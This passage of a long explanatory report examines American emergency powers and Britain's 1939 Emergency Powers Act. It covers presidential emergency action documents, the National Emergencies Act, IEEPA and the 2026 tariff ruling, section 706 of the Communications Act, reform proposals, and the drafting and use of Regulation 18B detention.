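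The drafts would go to each chamber's committees on homeland security or oversight, the judiciary, and intelligence, and to any other committee with jurisdiction over a draft's subject. The definition of a PEAD covers the approximately 56 documents mentioned in OLC's fiscal 2018 budget request. It also covers any other "precoordinated legal document" that is called a PEAD or serves the same function, so a president could not avoid the law by renaming the drafts.

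Section 2263 contains no exceptions. It doesn't allow disclosure to only eight congressional leaders, as the law on covert action does, or let a draft be withheld because it is classified or covered by executive privilege. The omission looks deliberate, because the same bill would require OLC to publish its opinions on budget law and lists several grounds for withholding those, including classification and privilege. Section 2263 doesn't require publication, so the drafts could stay secret from everyone else.

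The 30-day deadline starts only when the process of approving or revising a draft is complete, and that process can take years. A president could also sign a newly approved PEAD before the 30 days were up. Committees would already have the older versions, which might show what kind of power the president was likely to claim.

Committees could question officials about a draft or propose a law against it, but the section would not let them veto or amend it. The section also sets no penalty for a president who does not comply. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then and it becomes law.

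### The Presidential Records Act and future releases

Most of what the public knows about the Bush administration's review came from Bush's presidential library, and the law behind that release is now in dispute. Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the United States owns the records that presidents and their staff create in their official work. A president controls them while in office but may destroy them only in narrow circumstances, and the National Archives takes them over when the president leaves.

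The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) explains when the public can see presidential records under the Presidential Records Act. Access can begin five years after a president leaves office, but the president can restrict certain categories for up to 12 years. Even after that, both former and sitting presidents can claim privilege. For George W. Bush, the 12 years ended in January 2021, and the Brennan Center published its account of the PEAD papers in 2022. The Act does not declassify anything, so the Bush library could still withhold most of its pages on the review.

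On 1 April 2026 OLC declared the whole Act unconstitutional and advised that the president need not comply with it. OLC argued that Congress has no power over presidents' papers, which presidents had owned for most of the country's history, and that the Act undermines the independence of the office. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a similar law covering Richard Nixon's records, but OLC said that case differed enough not to control this one and was also wrongly decided. By custom the executive branch treats OLC's opinions as binding, though they do not bind Congress or the courts.

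Shaub (2026), a former OLC lawyer, argued against the opinion in detail in *A New Low?*. The opinion runs 52 pages without mentioning the Property Clause, which lets Congress make rules for federal property. It also relies on the principle that a law burdening executive power cannot be "necessary and proper" for carrying that power out. Shaub found no precedent for this principle, and noted that OLC itself told Congress in 1978 that it clearly could legislate to preserve presidents' historically valuable papers.

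The opinion's defenders include Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who worked for Bush's National Security Council. In NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026), he described the Act as a post-Watergate law that intruded too broadly on the executive, but he thought Congress could probably pass a more careful records law.

The dispute matters for PEADs partly because OLC is the only office known to review whether each draft is lawful. If Shaub is right, OLC either missed an obvious argument or left it out to reach the result the White House wanted, and it could do the same with a secret draft that no outside lawyer will read. A lawyer who accepted OLC's principle about burdens on executive power could also apply it beyond archives and argue that a president may ignore section 2263, or perhaps even the Non-Detention Act.

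The American Historical Association and American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued on 6 April. On 20 May Judge John Bates found the Act likely constitutional and ordered White House staff to follow its rules on preserving and disposing of records, according to Clearinghouse's *AMERICAN HISTORICAL ASSOCIATION v. TRUMP*. Mitchell, a blogger, quotes a passage from the opinion in which Bates wrote that the president was not exercising "executive power upon a blank slate", because Congress had already legislated. This is close to Jackson's reasoning about Truman.

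The order took effect on 26 May and covers the National Security Council, according to American Oversight's *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act* (2026). That helps any future history of PEADs, since the council's staff comment on the drafts. Bates did not extend the order to the president or vice president personally.

The government appealed, and the order stayed in force. At the hearing on 16 October, the appeals judges seemed to doubt the government's position, according to Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face over ‘sad’ push* (2026), which relied on a *New York Times* report. They noted that a president who owned the records could sell them or leave them to heirs. One of the three, Justin Walker, also had concerns about the Act. No ruling has been reported since, and the case may well go to the Supreme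 Court.

If the government wins, some of the records would survive. Copies and letters held by FEMA, Treasury, the FBI and OLC are agency records, which the Federal Records Act of 1950 protects separately. The papers most at risk are those held only in the White House, such as the National Security Council official's handwritten note on the communications statute.

Later administrations could also lose out. Shaub recalled that when he worked in the White House counsel's office, nobody in the office had first-hand knowledge of past administrations, so he and his colleagues asked the Archives for their records. A new president inherits PEADs with a similar lack of first-hand knowledge, and Bush's officials had to ask when and why anyone would use the communications draft.

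Trump's term ends in January 2029. If the Act survives, public access to his White House's papers on PEADs could begin in 2034 at the earliest, and the 12-year restrictions would run until 2041.

### The warnings about the 2026 midterms

Winer published his warning in April 2026, about six months before the midterm elections. In his scenario, Trump would declare the results rigged after Republicans lost one or both chambers of Congress, and federal agents would secure ballots where he disputed the outcome. Mass protests would follow. If arrests under ordinary law did not end them, Trump would declare a national emergency and use the PEADs to detain organisers, restrict communications and seize property. Winer presented this as a reason to prepare, not as a prediction.

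Winer's forecast depended on a long chain of events. Some of the early steps were plausible because Trump had refused to accept his defeat in 2020. The later steps were more speculative because Winer had to infer what the current drafts contain from declassified material about much older drafts.

Writing for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Herman argued in *Despite President Trump's Claims of Foreign Election Interference* (2026) that a president has no constitutional basis for taking over elections by declaring an emergency. In mid-October Trump declined to rule out an emergency related to the midterms, according to a Reuters report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Trump Won't Rule Out a National Emergency Over the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

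Trump's party lost heavily on 3 November. The next day, National Journal's *After midterms, Trump's message remains tone deaf* (2026) described him as talking about the White House ballroom again. A month later, there is still no report that he has used a PEAD. The central event in Winer's scenario has not happened, though the period he was worried about lasts until the old Congress's term ends on 3 January 2027.

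## American powers that wait for a declaration

Most American standby powers are in published statutes. The warnings about the 2026 midterms mostly depended on Trump declaring a national emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA), which grew out of a Senate inquiry into a single old proclamation, sets the rules for such declarations.

### Four emergencies at once

In June 1972 the Senate set up a committee to study the effects of ending the national emergency that Harry Truman had proclaimed in December 1950 over the Korean War. The proclamation was still in force, and the government was using it to help fight in Vietnam. Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, and Charles Mathias, a Republican from Maryland, co-chaired the committee.

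When the committee started work in 1973, it found three more proclamations that nobody had ended. Franklin Roosevelt had declared an emergency in March 1933 to close the banks during a financial panic. Richard Nixon had declared one in March 1970 so that military reservists could help move the mail during a postal strike, and another in August 1971 to put extra duties on imports. According to Relyea, members of Congress had hardly discussed these proclamations. The Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency (1973) wrote in October that the United States had been in a declared emergency since 9 March 1933.

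The committee counted 470 provisions of federal law that gave the executive extraordinary authority in an emergency. Most took effect only when a president declared an emergency, and any declaration activated all of these at once. Nixon's proclamation about the mail therefore also gave him powers unrelated to the mail, and no procedure existed for taking them away.

The committee unanimously proposed a bill in July 1974. The Senate passed it that October, but the House had spent much of the year on Nixon's impeachment and ran out of time. In September 1975 the House passed a new version by 388 votes to 5, with a floor amendment under which an emergency would end after a year unless the president continued it. Gerald Ford signed the Act on 14 September 1976.

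The NEA left the four old proclamations in place because presidents had issued them under their own constitutional authority. But in September 1978, two years after it became law, it made the statutory powers dormant again. From then on, a president who wanted those powers had to make a new declaration under the new rules.

### How the National Emergencies Act works

A president can declare an emergency without proving that one exists, because the Act neither defines the word nor requires any evidence. The president must send the declaration to Congress immediately and publish it in the *Federal Register*. (If a president ever signed a PEAD suspending the *Register*, the second of these duties would be hard to meet.)

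The president must also name the statutes to be used, and only those become available. This requirement was the main answer to the problem of 1973, when one proclamation made every emergency statute available. But a president can add statutes in further orders under the same declaration. George W. Bush and his successors kept adding statutes to the emergency of September 2001, and in October 2017 Donald Trump used it to deal with a long-running shortage of Air Force pilots.

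An emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the president publishes a notice continuing it. The notice can be very short and needs no one's approval. The oldest emergency still in effect, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's running list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), is the one Jimmy Carter declared on 14 November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Iran. Trump continued it in November 2025.

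Emergencies rarely end by mistake. One concerning Russian uranium expired in June 2013, after Barack Obama had declared a new one that protected the same property. Another, concerning Iranian oil, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. A second Iranian emergency, from April 1980, seems never to have been continued or formally ended. The government had lifted the restrictions imposed under it by January 1981, so there was little reason to check.

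While an emergency lasts, the president must keep a record of the orders issued under it and report the spending to Congress every six months. Each chamber must also meet every six months to consider a vote on whether to end the emergency, a duty Congress largely ignored for four decades.

The president can end an emergency early at any time. Congress can too, but since 1983 this has been much harder.

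### What *Chadha* changed

Under the 1976 Act, Congress could end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. This was a legislative veto, a device Congress had written into many laws since the 1930s. It let Congress give the executive a broad power and cancel particular uses of it later.

The Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case that did not involve emergency powers. Jagdish Chadha had come from Kenya as a student and stayed after his visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the House of Representatives used a legislative veto to overrule the suspension. The Court held that the House could not do this, because a vote that changes someone's legal rights is legislation, which under the Constitution must pass both chambers and go to the president for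 signature or veto. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that the ruling would invalidate nearly 200 other provisions.

The NEA's provision was also invalid, because it let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers but does not go to the president. In 1985 Congress required a joint resolution instead, which the president can veto like any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If all members vote, a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 of the 100 senators, even if everyone else in Congress wants it to end.

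The first real test came in February 2019, when Trump declared a national emergency after Congress had repeatedly refused most of the money he requested for a wall on the Mexican border. The declaration let him use a law on military construction funds that presidents had used only twice before. Goitein points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that unlawful border crossings were then close to a 40-year low. Trump said "I didn't need to do this" and that he wanted to build the wall faster.

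Both chambers voted to end the emergency, the Senate by 59 to 41. Under the original Act, those votes would have ended it. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the required two-thirds. Joe Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office in 2021.

A joint resolution can end an emergency when the president is willing to sign it. Biden signed one in April 2023 that ended the COVID-19 emergency about a month before his administration had planned to end it. This is a much weaker check than Congress thought it was enacting in 1976, when it expected to be able to end an emergency even if the president disagreed.

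### What presidents have declared

In its 2019 revision, the Brennan Center for Justice's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018) listed 123 provisions that a president could activate by declaring an emergency. Of these, 96 required only the president's signature. Another 12 had a minimal condition, such as a certificate from an agency head, whom the president could probably instruct to sign it. Only 15 had a substantial condition, such as a requirement that the emergency involve the armed forces. By October 2025 the total had grown to 137.

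Some of the provisions are trivial. One lets members of the Coast Guard act as notaries public, and another lets the interior secretary close a historic fort in Baltimore. Others are alarming, such as a power to suspend the ban on testing chemical and biological agents on people without their knowledge. Presidents seem never to have used about two-thirds of the provisions in the guide. The guide also covered 13 provisions that only Congress can activate.

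A declaration gives a president only the powers in the statutes. In August 2025 Trump took control of the police in Washington, D.C., under a law with a 30-day limit, and said he would declare a national emergency to keep control if Congress did not extend the limit. As Goitein notes, none of the 137 provisions gives a president authority over the city's police.

The number of emergencies in force has risen steadily, from 34 in September 2019 to 37 in November 2021. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, refers to more than 40, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number at 48. Most of these emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions against a foreign government or group. They accumulate because a president who let one lapse would have to lift the sanctions or find another law to support them. Even the emergencies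 that had ended by 2019 had lasted an average of 9.6 years.

Trump has declared emergencies more often in his second term than earlier presidents did, and on different subjects. Between 1981 and January 2025, presidents declared about seven per four-year term, according to a *New York Times* analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. Trump declared nine in the first eight months of his second term. The rate had already risen under Biden, who declared 11 in four years, but by much less.

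Goitein argues that almost all nine were ways around Congress on policy questions such as energy, tariffs and immigration, and that none answered a true emergency. The energy declaration of January 2025 supports her argument well. It was based on insufficient energy production, and agencies have used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews. Diamond (2026) observes in *One Emergency After Another* that the same administration was trying to stop wind power projects, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of electricity. Officials could reply that they were worried about reliable supply, and wind power is not always available when needed. That might explain a preference for coal or gas, but it is a weaker reason for blocking wind farms that would add to the total supply.

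Diamond also counts emergency orders, a broader category than declarations that covers any order or proclamation containing the word "emergency", except those that rest on sanctions law. In one year Trump issued roughly as many as any other president this century had issued in a whole presidency. Because the count depends on that word, it is only a rough measure of how much power presidents used. It also misses the many actions that agencies take on their own under a declaration.

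The most recent large example is the White House's order of 26 August 2026 on the electricity grid, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). It was issued out of concern that foreign-made equipment might contain hidden access points through which another country could reach it remotely. Willrich (2026) explains in *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* that the order authorises the energy secretary to prohibit future purchases of risky equipment and to impose conditions on equipment already in use. Trump had declared an emergency on the same subject in May 2020, and Biden suspended that order in January 2021. The danger may well be real, but it was not sudden, because a president had identified it six years earlier and Congress had ample time to pass an ordinary law about it.

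### IEEPA and the tariff ruling

The grid order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), by far the most used of the standby statutes. By September 2019, presidents had declared 62 emergencies under the NEA and cited IEEPA in all but five.

IEEPA came out of the same period of reform. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 had allowed presidents to control financial transactions in wartime, and later in any declared emergency. Roosevelt used it to close the banks in 1933, but his authority to do so was somewhat questionable, and Congress had to pass a law three days later to support him. In 1977 Congress limited the 1917 Act to declared wars and wrote IEEPA for other emergencies.

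To use IEEPA, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. In practice, presidents mostly use these powers to freeze bank accounts and ban trade.

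The requirement of a foreign interest limits the government less than it appears to. The government can freeze an American's property, or stop a deal between two Americans, if a foreigner has some interest in it, and it doesn't need a judge's approval first. But it can take ownership of property under IEEPA only from a foreign enemy, and only when the country is in armed hostilities or under foreign attack. After the 2020 election, one of Trump's lawyers urged him to seize voting machines under IEEPA. Goitein cites this limit on confiscation as one reason the seizure would have been illegal.

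In early 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and imposed tariffs to deal with both, which was a new use of IEEPA. He set duties of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. He could change the rates as often as he liked. In April he raised one of the duties on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent and, a day later, to 125 percent, which brought the total duty on most of those goods to 145 percent.

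Two groups of small businesses and 12 states sued. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The outcome therefore depended on two words in IEEPA, which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property.

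Six justices agreed that these words do not cover tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts gave several reasons for them:

- IEEPA has a long list of specific powers, and neither tariffs nor duties are on it. When Congress has let presidents set tariffs in other laws, it has used words like "duty" and usually set limits.
- The government could not point to any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission regulates the trading of shares, for example, but cannot tax it.
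- IEEPA covers exports in the same phrase as imports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Reading "regulate" to include taxation would make part of the law unconstitutional.
- No earlier president had found a power to raise revenue in IEEPA.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh made the best opposing argument in his dissent. He argued that IEEPA plainly lets a president ban imports, and that it would be odd if the law allowed a ban but not a tariff, which is milder. Roberts answered that a tariff differs in kind because it raises money from American importers for the Treasury. His answer is persuasive about taxation, but it leaves a president free to stop trade completely under the same law.

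The justices in the majority disagreed about how courts should read emergency statutes. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a court expects clear words before it accepts that Congress gave away a power of great economic or political importance. They rejected the government's request to exempt emergency laws from the doctrine. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary reading was enough and did not join that part of the opinion. A majority therefore supports reading the words carefully even when the president has declared an emergency, but no majority opinion holds that courts must be especially suspicious of broad claims under emergency laws.

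The Supreme Court did not decide whether the drug trade or the trade deficits were really emergencies. The government had argued that no court could review a declaration, and courts do often treat this as a political question that judges should not decide. In September 2026 Goitein told Abramsky that the justices had taken the same approach in four cases where Trump acted under a declared emergency. Each time they found that the law did not give him the power he claimed, and did not review the declaration.

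This approach works when a president stretches a statute, but it is of little use when the statute does grant the power and requires only a declaration. Diamond gives an example from the energy emergency. The Defense Production Act normally restricts how a president may invest in domestic industry, but a president can waive those restrictions during a declared national emergency. If a court will not examine the declaration, it has almost nothing left to review.

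The ruling also came slowly, about a year after the first IEEPA tariffs in February 2025, and in the meantime importers paid duties that the government had no authority to charge. On the day of the ruling, Trump signed an order ending certain tariffs.

### Section 706 and the internet

Of the 136 standby provisions in the Brennan Center for Justice's guide, 58 were first enacted more than half a century ago. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which puzzled officials during the Bush administration's review of its PEADs, shows what can happen when a president applies an old law to newer technology.

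The section makes radio stations easier to close than wire facilities. If the president proclaims a disaster or "other national emergency", or a need to preserve American neutrality, he or she may close any "station for radio communication", remove its equipment, or let a government department use the station in return for fair compensation.

Congress added the stricter rule for wires, which requires a state or threat of war, in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It covers "any facility or station for wire communication", and the power lasts until six months after the war or threat ends, unless Congress ends it sooner by concurrent resolution. Ending it that way is a legislative veto, so that provision almost certainly did not survive *Chadha*. It is unclear whether the NEA's yearly expiry applies to this power, because its trigger is a threat of war and does not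 include the word "emergency". That may be why Bush's officials asked whether they also needed a proclamation under the NEA.

The section doesn't mention the internet, but the Communications Act defines wire communication broadly. The definition covers the transmission of "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by "wire, cable, or other like connection", along with related facilities and services. An email sent through a fibre-optic cable easily fits that definition. The Supreme Court has also accepted that cable internet service falls within the federal government's general authority over communication by wire, though that case was about ordinary regulation.

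The section can also be read more narrowly. In 1942 Congress was thinking of telephone and telegraph companies, whose exchanges a government could occupy and run. The phrase "facility or station" suggests a physical place, so it fits a cable landing site or a data centre better than a website. Closing the internet would also stop banking, hospital systems and most public speech, on a scale that Congress could not have imagined in 1942. Justices who apply the major questions doctrine would probably ask for clearer wording, and a general shutdown would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

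A president's lawyers would have stronger statutory text for closing communications facilities than they had for tariffs, because Congress expressly authorised such closures but never mentioned tariffs in IEEPA. A court might well uphold the closure of particular cables or exchanges during a real war and still reject a national shutdown.

The distinction between wires and radio is also out of date. In 1942 the stricter rule for wires protected the telephone, the main way people talked at a distance. Today most people connect to the internet through a mobile network or Wi-Fi, which both use radio. A mobile phone mast is hard to describe as anything but a station for radio communication. If so, a president could close masts after proclaiming a disaster or "other national emergency", even without a threat of war, and cut off many of the people the rule for wires was supposed to protect.

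In June 2010, Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper proposed a modern law, the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency and order operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telecommunications networks, to take emergency measures. The measures had to be the least disruptive feasible and would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed them. A committee amendment required Congress's approval to extend them beyond 120 days.

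Opponents called the bill an internet "kill switch". Lieberman helped their case by saying in a television interview that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed to be able to do the same. The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave presidents a cruder power with fewer limits. Their reply had merit, because the bill included a time limit and a role for Congress, while section 706 let a president decide alone that a threat of war existed. But a new power designed for computer networks would also have been much easier to use than an old one that lawyers first had to interpret broadly.

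The bill never reached a vote in the full Senate. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests. The next month, the sponsors introduced a new version stating that no American official had authority to shut down the internet, but it also failed. After the public argument over the kill switch, presidents still have the older and vaguer power in Section 706, which remains in force with its wartime wording.

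### Making emergencies lapse unless Congress approves

Most reformers want emergencies to end unless Congress approves them. At present, an emergency continues unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to end it. Under the best-known proposal, the ARTICLE ONE Act, a president could still act immediately, but the emergency would end after 30 days unless a majority in both chambers voted to approve it.

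The rule would probably have changed the outcome in 2019. Trump could not have kept the border emergency going with the support of only a third of one chamber, and the Senate majority that voted to end it could have declined to approve it.

Requiring Congress to approve national emergencies has supporters in both parties. Aftergood (2019) reported in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* that the Senate version had 18 Republican co-sponsors while Trump, a Republican, was president. A Senate committee approved it by voice vote that July. Conservatives had new reasons to support it under Biden, who tried to use the COVID-19 emergency to cancel about $430 billion of student debt until the Supreme Court stopped him. In *The Constitution and Emergencies*, the Heritage Foundation accused presidents of both parties of using emergency powers for political programmes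 they could not otherwise carry out. Lawmakers introduced similar bills in the 2023–24 Congress, some of which would have required the president to estimate how long each emergency would last.

The main recorded objection to the approval rule concerns sanctions. Presidents want to freeze a foreign government's assets and keep them frozen without asking Congress every year, partly because a government that expects the sanctions to lapse has less reason to negotiate. The Senate committee accepted this argument and exempted emergencies that rely on IEEPA alone. It kept the rule for any declaration that combined IEEPA with other emergency powers, so that a president could not use the exemption to avoid approval for those other powers.

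But the exemption is very large. Of the 34 emergencies in force in 2019, all but three were IEEPA emergencies. The 2025 tariffs also rested on IEEPA, and the bill would not have given Congress an early vote on them. A narrower exemption, limited to freezing assets and banning transactions with named foreign targets, would protect ordinary sanctions without covering every other use of the law. Congress has shown little interest in supervising these emergencies. Until 2023 it had never tried to end one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, and it had often told presidents to impose more sanctions.

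Congress might also be unable to act when it needed to. An attack could prevent members from meeting, though a statute could address that by starting the 30 days when they next assembled. Ordinary deadlock is harder to solve. The House rejected the first gasoline rationing plan in 1979, and a divided Congress could let a necessary power lapse because neither party wanted to be blamed for it. Congress might instead approve most emergencies, as the Congressional Budget Office expected it to do under the 2019 bill, although the office thought there might be fewer emergencies or shorter ones. Even if most votes succeeded, members would have to take responsibility for an emergency, which they can now avoid by doing nothing.

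Interest in these powers revived after the 2026 midterms. On 20 November 2026 the law professor Ilya Somin argued in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* that presidents treat them as if they had no limits. He and the legal scholar Joshua Braver want short expiry dates, approval by Congress and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

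Any such law needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and Diamond expects him to veto it. Any president would have strong reason to do the same.

Diamond therefore thinks the courts should do more. Judges could look harder at whether an agency's stated reason for using an emergency power is the real one, and order the government to produce evidence when they doubt it. The Supreme Court did something similar in 2019, when it blocked a citizenship question on the census after finding that the official explanation was contrived. Judges would still be reluctant to do this in a fast-moving crisis, when the facts might be secret and a mistake could lead to deaths. They would find it easier with the energy emergency, where most of the facts are public and the government has had nearly two years to explain itself.

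## Bills and plans kept ready for a legislature

With a standby bill, or a plan that needs approval, the legislature votes before anyone can use the power, whereas most American reformers want Congress to vote soon after a president declares an emergency. Britain's Emergency Powers (Defence) Act of 1939, the American Defense Resources Act and the gasoline rationing plan of 1980 all needed a vote of this kind. But legislators had different chances to examine them. Most British MPs had only hours to consider the 1939 bill, a House subcommittee saw the Defense Resources Act at a briefing, and Congress argued about the rationing plan for years.

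### Britain prepares its war powers

Britain entered the First World War with no emergency powers bill drafted. The War Office had long wanted a single statute on emergency powers, but successive governments preferred the flexibility of the common law, and according to *Public Order in Britain* they still did less than five weeks before the war. The home secretary, Reginald McKenna, introduced the Defence of the Realm Bill on 7 August 1914, three days after Britain declared war. Samuel Hoare, then an MP, recalled in a 1939 parliamentary debate (Hansard) that McKenna had come with no draft and half a sheet of notes. Both Houses passed the bill the next day, without meaningful debate according to *A Very British Dictatorship*. About half a dozen such bills passed during the war, and Hoare thought they had left the law ragged and confused.

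Britain spent much longer preparing emergency legislation for the Second World War than for the First. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, set up a War Emergency Legislation Committee in 1924. The National Archives' *Committee of Imperial Defence* also lists an interdepartmental committee on the defence bill and regulations, which worked from 1935 to 1937, and a War Legislation Committee that took over in 1937. Officials reviewed and reorganised the regulations of 1914 to 1918 and tried to cover every contingency they could reasonably foresee.

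Britain prepared a bill and a long code of accompanying regulations. Once Parliament passed the bill, ministers would issue the regulations by Order in Council, a formal order that the king makes on their advice. Parliament could annul the regulations only after they were issued. Australia adapted the British texts and kept its own drafts in Canberra. On 24 August 1939, the day Britain's bill became law, Australia's Defence Committee recommended approving the Australian drafts, according to Historic Hansard (1939).

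The most contentious draft dealt with detention without trial. In the First World War the government could detain British subjects this way only if they had "hostile origin or associations", and it never held more than about 70 at once. *Rhetoric, Reality, and Regulation 18B*, a 1987 lecture by the legal historian Simpson, traces a wider version of this power to a committee under Claud Schuster, the senior official in the Lord Chancellor's department. Schuster expected trouble from people with "internationalist" affiliations and from those who merely opposed the war. In 1937 his committee produced a text that let the home secretary detain anyone if satisfied that this was necessary to stop them harming public safety or defence. The government then put the text away because Parliament would never have accepted it in peacetime.

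Under the early plans, detainees could take their case to an advisory committee led by a judge or former judge, with a lawyer to represent them. A memorandum of October 1938 suggested adding two MPs to the committee. By the time the regulation came into force, the government had dropped the right to a lawyer and the requirement for a judge. The drafts were secret, so nobody outside government could object.

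In May 1939 Vernon Kell, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, asked the Home Office to have detention orders signed in advance and left with him, whereas American PEADs stay unsigned until a crisis. Alexander Maxwell, the senior official at the Home Office, thought it improper for a home secretary to sign orders under a power that did not yet exist, and Kell did not get the signed orders.

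### One evening in August 1939

According to Hansard, on 24 August 1939, with war likely, the government asked for the bill to pass both Houses and receive royal assent that night. Hoare, by then home secretary, opened the main Commons debate at 6.45 pm. MPs were still discussing amendments at 9.11, and the Lords were debating the bill by 9.44. The Speaker returned to the chair at ten o'clock and soon afterwards reported the royal assent, about three and a half hours after the debate opened.

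Parliament had needed only a day or so in 1914, without a draft prepared in advance, so fifteen years of preparation saved little parliamentary time. The main gain was that ministers had their powers, and a code of regulations to issue under them, ten days before Britain declared war on 3 September 1939. Hoare argued that aircraft had made war too fast for a government to wait until fighting began. Edmund Harvey, an MP who had also been present in 1914, favoured acting early because he thought the House would be too excited on the day of a declaration of war to consider such a bill properly.

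The UK's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939* allowed any regulations that appeared "necessary or expedient" for purposes such as public safety and the defence of the realm. These regulations could provide for detention, searches and the taking of property other than land, and could suspend or amend any Act of Parliament.

Opposition leaders, who had seen the bill before the debate, obtained a time limit, under which the Act would expire after one year unless both Houses asked for more. Hoare presented this as a safeguard, but the Liberal MP Richard Acland replied that a time limit should obviously have been there from the start. The officials had, surprisingly, left it out. Acland wanted a limit of one or two months, extended automatically if war broke out, but the Act kept the one-year limit.

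Hoare also refused to make each regulation lapse unless the Commons approved it. He said that a war might require hundreds of regulations a year and that MPs would resent spending day after day on them. Under the Act, either House could annul a regulation within 28 sitting days, according to Hansard's report of the Lords debate. MPs also proposed that a High Court judge should have the final decision on detention. Hoare insisted that the executive had to decide, but he was open to an advisory committee, and the MPs withdrew their amendment.

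MPs mostly got promises rather than changes to the text. Hoare said the government would not use the regulations to interfere in labour disputes, and would not introduce internment or press censorship until the country was involved in hostilities. The government did not quite keep its promise on internment, because the order containing Regulation 18B, the detention rule, is dated 1 September, two days before Britain declared war.

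Hoare also hoped that one Act would be enough this time, but in May 1940 Parliament had to pass another, which let ministers require people to place themselves, their services and their property at the government's disposal.

### How Regulation 18B changed

MPs could read the regulations once the government presented them on 5 September. On 31 October the Liberal MP Dingle Foot moved to annul the order of 1 September (Hansard, *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, 1939*). Regulation 18B allowed the home secretary to detain people indefinitely or restrict their jobs, possessions, contacts and expression of opinions. Other rules in the order banned attempts to influence public opinion in ways likely to harm the war effort, and allowed curfews and bans on public meetings.

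John Anderson, who had replaced Hoare as home secretary, defended 18B as substantially the same as the rule in the previous war. Foot pointed out that the earlier rule had covered only people of hostile origin or association. Anderson admitted that 18B lacked this limit, and said that the government now also had to deal with others, such as members of the Irish Republican Army. He gave way more easily on the curfew, which the drafters had included for completeness, and said he would not regret losing it. Officials trying to foresee every contingency have little reason to leave a power out, which is a good reason to have someone else review their drafts.

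Anderson said that by then the government had detained 35 people under 18B. Simpson gives a lower figure of about 26 orders by late November. The advisory committee had examined 24 cases and recommended releasing six people, two of them without restrictions. Those two had grown up in Germany and spoke only German, but they convinced the committee that they had come to Britain to escape.

Hoare, speaking for the government at the end of the debate, offered a compromise. The regulations would stay in force while ministers consulted members from all sides. The government would then reissue the whole set with amendments, and MPs would have another 28 days to challenge it. Foot withdrew his motion.

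The new 18B appeared on 23 November. The home secretary now needed "reasonable cause to believe" that a person had hostile origin or associations, or had recently been involved in acts against public safety or defence. He also had to believe that it was necessary to control the person for that reason. In response, Home Office officials reviewed the cases of the 24 people still in detention, and Anderson initialled a summary of each one.

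The consultation took just over three weeks and did not reduce readiness, because the old regulations stayed in force. But the wider rule had already been in use for nearly three months. If the government had published the draft in 1937, MPs could have made the same objection before anyone was detained. They might also have rejected the draft outright, which was why officials had withheld it.

### How Regulation 18B was used

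The government used the amended rule sparingly at first. By the end of April 1940 it had made 136 orders, and 58 people were in detention. The new wording may have kept these numbers low, but there was also little fighting in western Europe that winter.

After Germany's advances that spring, ministers feared that a network of traitors was at work in Britain. Officials devised an "omnibus order", which Anderson could sign once for a list of names. The first list had 275 people with Italian connections. On 22 May the cabinet decided to detain leading members of Oswald Mosley's British Union of Fascists. The party was still legal, and its members did not fit the categories that MPs had obtained in November. That same day, without repeating the earlier three-week consultation, the government amended 18B to cover members of organisations that were under foreign influence or sympathised with an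 enemy's system of government.

Anderson made 826 orders in June. Simpson calculates that even ten minutes on each would have taken him 137 hours, so his personal judgment of each case, the main legal safeguard, can hardly have been more than a formality. The number in detention peaked at 1,428 at the end of August. The officials who had prepared for the power had badly underestimated how widely the government would use it. In January 1939 MI5 expected to need about 50 detentions, and its list that August had 23 names.

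The advisory committee was a real check in that Anderson accepted all its recommendations. But it barred lawyers from its hearings, and its chairman, Norman Birkett, wrote that it resolved any doubt in the country's favour and against the individual. Detainees received a statement of reasons based on MI5's account of the case. These might differ from the home secretary's own reasons, which the committee never learned.

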